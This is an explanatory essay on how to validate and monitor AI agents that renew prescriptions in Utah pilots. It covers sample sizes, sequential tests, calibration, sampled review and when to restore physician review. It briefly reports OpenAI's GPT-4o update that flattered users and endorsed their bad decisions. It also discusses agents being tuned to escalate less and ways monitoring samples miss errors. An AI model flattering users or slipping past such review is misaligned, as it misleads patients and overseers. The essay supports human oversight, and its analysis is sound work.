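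A trial that compares an AI's answers with an independent reference standard provides stronger evidence. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the 2018 test of a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took more detailed images, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images, not the AI's answers, to establish who had the disease.

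The researchers decided beforehand that the system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it. The evidence was less conclusive for detection than for clearing. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the true detection rate could plausibly have been as low as 81.8%, below the required 85%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of a newer system, with three studies and over 1,200 patients.

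Utah's pilots have the same problem with numbers, but much worse. The state can learn whether an agent refuses unsafe renewals only from unsafe requests. If 3% of requests are unsafe, 250 requests will include about seven or eight. An agent that refused all seven could still plausibly let through a third of unsafe requests in the long run. A trial can solve this by recruiting more of the relevant patients, and a company can do the same in shadow running by choosing difficult past cases.

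But prescribing has no equivalent of the Wisconsin reading centre. A panel of physicians with full charts would come closest, but it would be slow and expensive, and its members would sometimes disagree. The state could afford to have a panel review a few hundred cases, but probably not the tens of thousands needed to rule out rare harms.

Driverless cars raised this question earlier. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by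 test driving alone before selling the cars.

Since then, companies have put driverless cars on the road without waiting for that proof, and have measured harms more common than deaths. Kusano and colleagues, mostly researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, published a study in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about a fifth of RAND's distance. They estimated that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. The study covered too few miles to compare deaths usefully, but serious injuries are closely enough related to deaths to be informative.

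The same approach could apply to an agent that renews prescriptions, with abnormal blood tests or emergency visits in place of deaths. But Waymo could compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, using police and insurance records, while Utah has no comparable record of how often doctors renew prescriptions wrongly.

### Checking every month and stopping when it looks good

Companies in Utah's programme meet the state every month to go over the cumulative results. Officials should check that often in case patients are being harmed. But reducing review the first time the results look good is a problem, because each check gives a weak agent another chance to look good by luck.

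The agent with a true agreement rate of 93% had a 29% chance of scoring 95% or better in 100 cases. If the company can retry with 100 new cases after each failure, the agent has an 82% chance of passing within five attempts. If an agent errs in 2% of cases and reviewers notice 40% of its errors, there is a 13% chance that they find no errors in a batch of 250, and a 51% chance that this happens at least once in five batches. An organisation that reports only the successful batch is presenting much weaker evidence than it seems to be, even though it has falsified nothing.

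The simplest protection is to fix the number of cases in advance and check the results only once, at the end. That can waste effort, since a very good agent has to complete every case and a very bad one may continue long after its faults are obvious. Sequential tests avoid this because they are designed for results to be checked repeatedly. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War, partly to inspect munitions without testing more of them than necessary.

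To use Wald's test, the organisation chooses an acceptable error rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 3%. It also chooses how often it will tolerate a wrong conclusion, say 5% of the time in each direction. After each case, it updates a running score of how much better one rate fits the results than the other. An error counts towards 3%, and a sound recommendation counts slightly towards 1%. The test ends when the score crosses a limit on either side.

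With these choices, the agent passes after 145 cases without an error. Each error adds about 55 cases to the number it needs, so an agent with two errors passes after 254. It fails if it makes its third error within the first 20 cases or its fourth within the first 75. Officials can check the results after every case without raising the risk of a lucky pass much above 5%.

The test needs the same correction for missed errors as before. If reviewers notice only 40% of errors, the agent needs about 365 apparently clean cases instead of 145. Drug trials often use a related method, in which researchers analyze the results at a few planned points and apply a stricter standard each time. With five analyses, each has to meet a standard of about 1.6% to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. With the ordinary 5% standard each time, that risk would be about 14%.

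A state can reasonably stop a pilot on much weaker evidence than it needs to expand one, because patients may get hurt if it removes review after good luck, while physicians lose some time if it restores full review after bad luck.

### How many errors are tolerable

An organisation can't use these calculations alone to decide whether an error rate of 3% or 0.3% is good enough, because that depends on the consequences of an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already weighs severity and reversibility. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, similarly defended the company's smaller numbers by telling the LA Times that its creams carry much lower risk than many other drugs.

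A rough calculation shows how much difference this should make. Suppose that having a physician approve a case beforehand costs $5, including the patient's wait, and that each error the physician stops would have done harm worth *H* dollars. If physicians have noticed no errors in *n* cases, they are probably stopping errors in at most 3/*n* of cases, so their review is worth at most 3*H*/*n* dollars a case. Once that is less than $5, the review costs more than it is worth. The harm values here are made up:

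| What a wrong recommendation typically does | Harm prevented by stopping it | Cases needed with no error noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Dries and irritates the skin | $50 | 30 |
| Sometimes leads to a hospital stay | $5,000 | 3,000 |
| Often causes serious bleeding | $100,000 | 60,000 |

The reviewers' detection rate doesn't appear in this calculation, because reviewers who miss most errors also prevent little harm. The calculation therefore shows only whether the present review is worth its cost, not whether the agent is safe. If reviewers miss nine errors in ten, the organisation might be right to end their review even though the agent isn't safe enough to act. It may then need better reviewers or a different agent.

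*H* depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone. For most lisinopril renewals, moving from approval before action to review after the fact adds little harm, so a modest record can justify it. Moving from there to sampled review needs far more evidence, because an unchecked wrong renewal may continue for 90 days. When an agent's actions cannot be undone, nearly all the extra harm comes from giving up approval before action.

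The human error rate matters too. If doctors get 4% of renewals wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong, a state that requires a 0.1% error rate before it reduces review will leave patients with the worse decisions. But the state would have to measure both rates. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 renewals handled by doctors and another 1,100 handled by the agent, all checked against a reference standard. Telling 3% from 2% would take about 3,800 of each. Researchers would also have to compare the kinds of mistake, because doctors' slips are scattered among many patients, while a fault in the agent can affect everyone who takes the same drug.

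By these standards, Nolla's 100 cases are probably enough to let a physician check a cream prescription afterwards instead of beforehand when the worst likely result is sore skin, but they are too few to show that the agent reliably recognises pregnancy. If three of those patients were pregnant and the agent stopped all three prescriptions, it could still plausibly miss more than half of pregnant patients. Nolla can test this far better before launch by running thousands of invented patients through the rule that is supposed to stop the prescription.

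Doctronic's 250 cases in each drug group could justify checking routine blood-pressure renewals soon after they are issued instead of before, if someone has shown that the reviewers catch a reasonable share of errors. For rivaroxaban, a single wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed, and 250 cases with no errors found would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about one in 80, or one in 33 if reviewers notice only 40% of errors.

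## Does the agent's record still hold once review is reduced?

The sample sizes needed to pass a gate are calculated on the assumption that the agent's error rate will stay the same after the test. But the test covers one version of the software, the patients who happened to use it, and a period when physicians were checking every case. All of these can change after the agent passes.

### A new version of the agent

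Doctronic's agent escalated 28 of every 100 requests. Physicians considered about nine of those escalations overcautious, so Doctronic says it could tune the agent to approve more. Tuning is unlikely to add exactly those nine to the approvals. Suppose the new version approves 12 of the 28, including three that needed a doctor. It would then recommend 84 renewals instead of 72, and 3.6% of them would be wrong even if it made no other mistakes. These errors couldn't have appeared in the old version's record, because that version never approved such cases.

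An update can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their bad decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. A renewal agent built on a model with this flaw might be quicker to believe a patient who says the last potassium test was fine.

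Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly. The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed doesn't appear to require another period of full review after such a change, however large.

### Different patients and different answers

Even if the software stays the same, its error rate can rise when the patients change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a University of Michigan hospital that used a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

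In Utah, the change is likely to be slower. Patients often return for more prescriptions, and Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many older Americans have several chronic conditions and take several drugs. If these patients keep returning, the agent's cases will become more complicated, and more of them will be second or third renewals, when the patient's last examination is further in the past. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician, and the accepted standard of care for each drug determines that limit.

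Returning patients also learn how the agent works. Someone who once reported a headache and had to wait for a doctor may not mention a headache next time. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documents similar learning in Colombia, which gave households a poverty score based on a survey and offered benefits to those below a cutoff. After local officials learned the formula, an implausible number of scores appeared just below the cutoff, probably in large part because officials manipulated them. The score had once measured poverty fairly well, but it became less reliable because people knew how it would be used.

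Becker's Hospital Review reported a related concern that people with substance use disorders might manipulate automated systems to get drugs. In Utah, the ban on controlled substances removes much of the incentive. An ordinary patient who only wants to avoid a delay is harder to guard against, because they really do take the drug. The state could look for this by checking whether patients report fewer side effects on their third renewal than on their first, and by comparing a sample of their answers with their medical records.

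### Repairs that reviewers make along the way

Reviewers may help an agent as well as judge its work. Claude Code users, for example, often interrupt the agent to supply missing context or correct it. If the finished code works, a manager may credit the agent with a success that depended on the user's help. Without the user watching, the same agent might have delivered broken code.

A physician in Utah could similarly notice that the agent had misread a dose, phone the patient, correct the record and approve the renewal. One of Doctronic's benchmarks is the share of eligible requests approved "without modification", so the company could detect these corrections if physicians recorded every one. Physicians are most likely to leave out small corrections, which take less time to make than to write down.

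These repairs become harder in the second phase, when the physician reads the case after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Objecting then means calling back a patient who may already have taken the tablets, so a physician with mild doubts may let the renewal stand. Physicians could therefore agree with the agent more often in the second phase than in the first, even if the agent had not improved.

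### Scope creep

Michelle Mello has warned about vendors changing a system after its approval, a problem TechTarget reported as "scope creep". Her warning also covers the spread of AI to new tasks. She told Marketplace that after saying yes to one use, "we end up admitting a much larger presence of AI in healthcare" than anyone had planned.

Utah's programme expanded within a year from prescription renewals to first-time acne prescriptions, and the state has announced agreements with two large health systems for future pilots, according to Holland & Knight. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, for low-risk problems if the system proved safe.

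The agent's record on renewals would be of little help in judging how well it would prescribe antibiotics. When the agent renews lisinopril, a doctor has already diagnosed high blood pressure and chosen the drug. To treat a sore throat, the agent would have to decide whether the patient had a bacterial infection.

Still, the new pilots aren't a clear example of what Mello fears, because each has its own agreement and starts with clinicians reviewing the agent's work. Doctronic also can't use its waiver for services outside its proposal. A change within a pilot, such as a lower threshold for approving renewals, is the greater risk because no gate applies to it and the public may not learn of it.

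### Which changes should restart validation

Sending an agent back to the beginning after every update would discourage companies from fixing faults. It makes more sense to ask which cases the change could affect:

| Change | Why the old record may not apply | Reasonable check before reducing review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approves more requests | It now decides cases it used to escalate | Physicians approve the newly released cases in advance |
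| New underlying model | Any part of its behaviour may differ | Rerun old cases, then return to approval before action for a time |
| New wording of questions | Patients may give different answers | Review conversations with new patients |
| New drug or group of patients | There is no record for them | Full validation for the new group |
| Correction to one rule, such as a drug interaction | Other behaviour should stay the same | Test the rule and rerun old cases |

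Rerunning old cases takes little of physicians' time because they need to read only those where the two versions disagree. If the versions give the same answer in 1,940 of 2,000 cases, physicians read the other 60. This shows whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also can't show how patients would respond to a new question, since the old transcripts contain answers to the old one.

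The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices have planned changes reviewed in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's guide to an earlier version of the guidance, explains that the plan replaces separate authorisation for each significant change.

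Such a plan might let Doctronic approve more lisinopril renewals if the new version first passed a test on 2,000 old cases and physicians then approved the first few hundred newly released renewals. The state would have agreed to the test before anyone knew the result. This works well for changes the company can foresee, but it is less useful when a supplier retires the underlying model and the company has to move to one that didn't exist when it wrote the plan.

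Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that substantially modifies such a system will have to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the company specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

Utah officials can amend Doctronic's protocol to impose conditions on a new version, but only if they know about it. The agreement would be stronger if it required the company to announce each significant change and show its test results.

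### Sending only some cases to people

When an organisation reduces review, it can still have physicians review the cases where an error would do the most harm or where the agent is most likely to be wrong.

Routing by harm is the simpler of the two because it can rely on fixed rules, such as Nolla's hard stops for severe acne and pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that future proposals for new prescriptions must also include "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", meaning software rules that always give the same result for the same input. Retuning the model doesn't change these rules. But a pregnancy rule still depends on what the patient says, so it won't stop a prescription for someone who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

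Routing by the agent's own uncertainty can find difficult cases that nobody wrote a rule for. The agent states how confident it is in each recommendation, and those below some threshold go to a physician. This is only useful if the agent is right about as often as it claims to be, a property called calibration. To check it, the organisation groups cases by stated confidence and compares each group with a reference standard. Here are 1,000 invented renewals:

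| Agent's stated confidence | Renewals | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 800 | 8 |
| 90% to 99% | 150 | 6 |
| Below 90% | 50 | 6 |

If physicians read only the 200 renewals in which the agent was less confident, they will see 12 of the 20 errors for a fifth of the work. At a 40% detection rate they would catch about five, compared with eight if they read all 1,000. That is a worthwhile tradeoff, but it depends on the agent being right about 99% of the other 800. If 40 of those were wrong, most of its errors would be in cases that nobody reads.

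Calibration can also get worse when a company changes the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely after initial training, but much less closely after further training that made it more helpful. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a good reason to repeat the calibration check after each update.

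Even a well-calibrated agent will be confident in some of its wrong answers. The lisinopril patient who misremembers a potassium test gives clear, consistent answers, so the agent's confidence stays high and the case goes into the top group. To find errors like this, physicians also need to check a random sample of the cases that neither the rules nor the agent flagged against the patients' charts.

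The results of reduced review also depend on which cases are sampled. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials told the board that the third phase would use random sampling. The signed agreement provides for a "structured sampling approach" but doesn't specify who chooses the cases. If the company chose them, it could unintentionally favour easy ones. The state or an outside auditor could prevent this by drawing the case numbers at random.

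Someone also has to decide how readily the agent escalates. The policy office says it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that every case the agent keeps saves a physician's time. Regular checks on a random sample of cases are the best protection against a company gradually making the agent escalate less.

### What a monthly sample can find

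Suppose an agent renews 200 prescriptions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. A physician checks a random 10%, or 20 cases. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the physician notices 40% of errors, each checked case has a 0.4% chance of producing a noticed error, and the chance of noticing at least one in a month falls to 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%.

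The agent would make about 24 errors in a year, and there is a 38% chance that the reviewers would notice none of them. Twelve clean monthly reports in a row would therefore be weak evidence that the agent makes few errors.

A larger sample helps, though more slowly than one might hope:

| Cases checked out of 200 | Chance the sample contains an error | Chance reviewers notice one |
|---|---|---|
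| 20 (10%) | 18% | 8% |
| 50 (25%) | 39% | 18% |
| 100 (50%) | 63% | 33% |
| 200 (all) | 87% | 55% |

Helping reviewers notice more errors is about as effective as having them check more cases. If they noticed 80% of errors instead of 40%, checking 20 cases would give them a 15% chance of noticing at least one, the same as checking 40 cases at the lower rate. Giving the physician access to laboratory results may therefore be cheaper than paying for twice as many reviews.

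The organisation can also check risky cases more often. Suppose 40 of the 200 renewals are for blood thinners and similar drugs, with a 3% error rate, and the other 160 have a 0.5% error rate. The overall rate is still 1%. If the physician uses 15 of the 20 checks on the risky group and five on the rest, the chance that the sample contains an error rises from 18% to 38%, and the chance of noticing one rises from 8% to 17%, almost as high as with a random sample of 50. The errors this sampling finds are also more likely to be dangerous.

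But the organisation learns very little about the other 160 renewals from five checks. It also can't average the results as if all 20 cases were alike, because each risky case in the sample stands for fewer than three renewals, while each of the others stands for 32. Without weighting, the estimated error rate would average 2.4%, more than twice the true rate, so the calculation has to weight each case by the number of renewals it stands for.

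The number of cases checked matters much more than the percentage. With 20,000 renewals a month, the same 10% sample would include about 20 errors, and reviewers would notice about eight. Utah's agreements set percentages, so the samples will be weakest when an agent has just left full review and few patients are using it. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year, but Fierce Healthcare described the sample behind the first five months' results as small. A rule such as "10% or 200 cases, whichever is greater" would avoid the problem by having reviewers check every case until the volume grew.

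### When to restore review

An organisation can more easily justify reducing review if it has already decided what would make it reverse the reduction, as Utah has for severe failures in Nolla's pilot. Doctronic must report the adverse outcomes it learns of, but it may never learn of many, because a patient's own doctor may not know that Doctronic renewed the drug.

The monthly sample could provide a second trigger, if it is large enough. Suppose the organisation accepts a 1% error rate and wants to detect a rise to 5%, perhaps after an update. If reviewers do 20 checks a month and notice 40% of the errors in them, the organisation might restore full review when they notice two errors within three months. At a 1% error rate, that rule would have about a 2% chance of causing a false alarm in any three months. At 5%, the agent would be making about ten errors a month, but the rule would have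 only a 34% chance of restoring full review in the first three months.

With 2,000 renewals and 200 checks a month, the organisation could restore review whenever reviewers noticed three errors in one month. This would happen in about 5% of months at the acceptable error rate and 76% at the higher rate. A small pilot's sample can't provide this kind of warning, so the people running it should respond to a single serious error rather than wait for a pattern.

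An organisation could also restore review before anyone finds an error, such as when the company changes the model, when the agent suddenly escalates much less, or when reviewers start missing seeded errors. Late monthly checks could be another trigger, because the case for less review depends on those checks being done. Restoring review for one drug group would often be enough, so that a fault in how the agent handles blood thinners doesn't make every lisinopril patient wait.

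Restoring review takes staff. At four minutes a case, checking 200 renewals a month takes about 13 hours, while approving 2,000 takes about 133. A company that had let its reviewers go would have to stop the agent or rush the reviews. Doctronic says in its proposal that more than 100 physicians in its network practise in Utah, so it could probably staff the reviews. A hospital or software company that had cut its staff because the agent was doing the work would find this much harder.

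### Whether experts could take the work back

The people who return to the work may also be worse at it than before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors performed without this help once they were used to it.

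Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

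A drop of that size would matter to patients, and it appeared within months among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed too. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the rate without AI before the change. Loss of skill can't easily explain that, which suggests that workload or a difference in the patients accounts for at least part of the fall.

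A more convincing replication would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to keep working without it, give both groups similar workloads and follow them for a year or more. It would also test whether doctors regain the skill. If they regain it within a week of practice, an organisation can plan to restore review gradually. If they take months, it may have no safe way to reverse the reduction in review.

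The result may not carry over well to prescription renewals. Finding a small growth on video depends on constant visual attention, which could fade quickly when software helps with the search. Judging whether a patient should stay on lisinopril depends more on medical knowledge. Programmers who delegate most of their work are probably at greater risk of losing skill than physicians who still see patients, and younger staff may never acquire it.

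If experts stay in practice by regularly handling some cases without the agent, the organisation can also check their answers to those cases against a reference standard to see whether they are losing skill. It will need results from before it reduced review for comparison. In Utah, that means testing the physicians during the first phase, while they still decide every renewal.
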